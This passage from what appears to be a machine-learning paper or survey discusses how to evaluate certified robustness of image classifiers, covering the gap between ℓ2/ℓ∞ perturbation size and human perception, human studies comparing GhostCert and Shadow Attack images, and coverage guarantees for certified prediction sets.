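Beyond the certified radius, ℓ2 length is a poor measure of whether a person would notice the change. A perturbation of length 13.28, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about 9 brightness levels and leaves the correct label the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that a perturbation of similar length, 19, can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changes the correct label.

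Tramèr and colleagues also found that a certified radius can be too large. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST digits against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered digits so that people would read them differently. On 100 images altered by an automatic method, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same for some images that people read as a different digit.

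An evaluator therefore needs to ask people whether the attacked image still shows the same thing and whether they can pick it out next to the original. The GhostCert study instead showed people one image from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack and asked which looked more natural. They chose GhostCert's image 74% of the time at a budget of 2 and about 60% of the time at budgets of 6 to 10. This shows that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous than the Shadow Attack's, but they could still be visible.

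Prediction sets need the same tests, although none of these attacks targets them. For RCP1, the evaluator can use the half-space bound to plot the minimum guaranteed coverage beside the results. Sets built for 90% coverage at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.5 are guaranteed only 78% coverage at 0.5, 41% at 1.0, and practically none at the length of 4 that GhostCert used. The closest equivalent of a certified wrong answer is a set whose only label is wrong, so the evaluator should report how often such sets occur at each distance.
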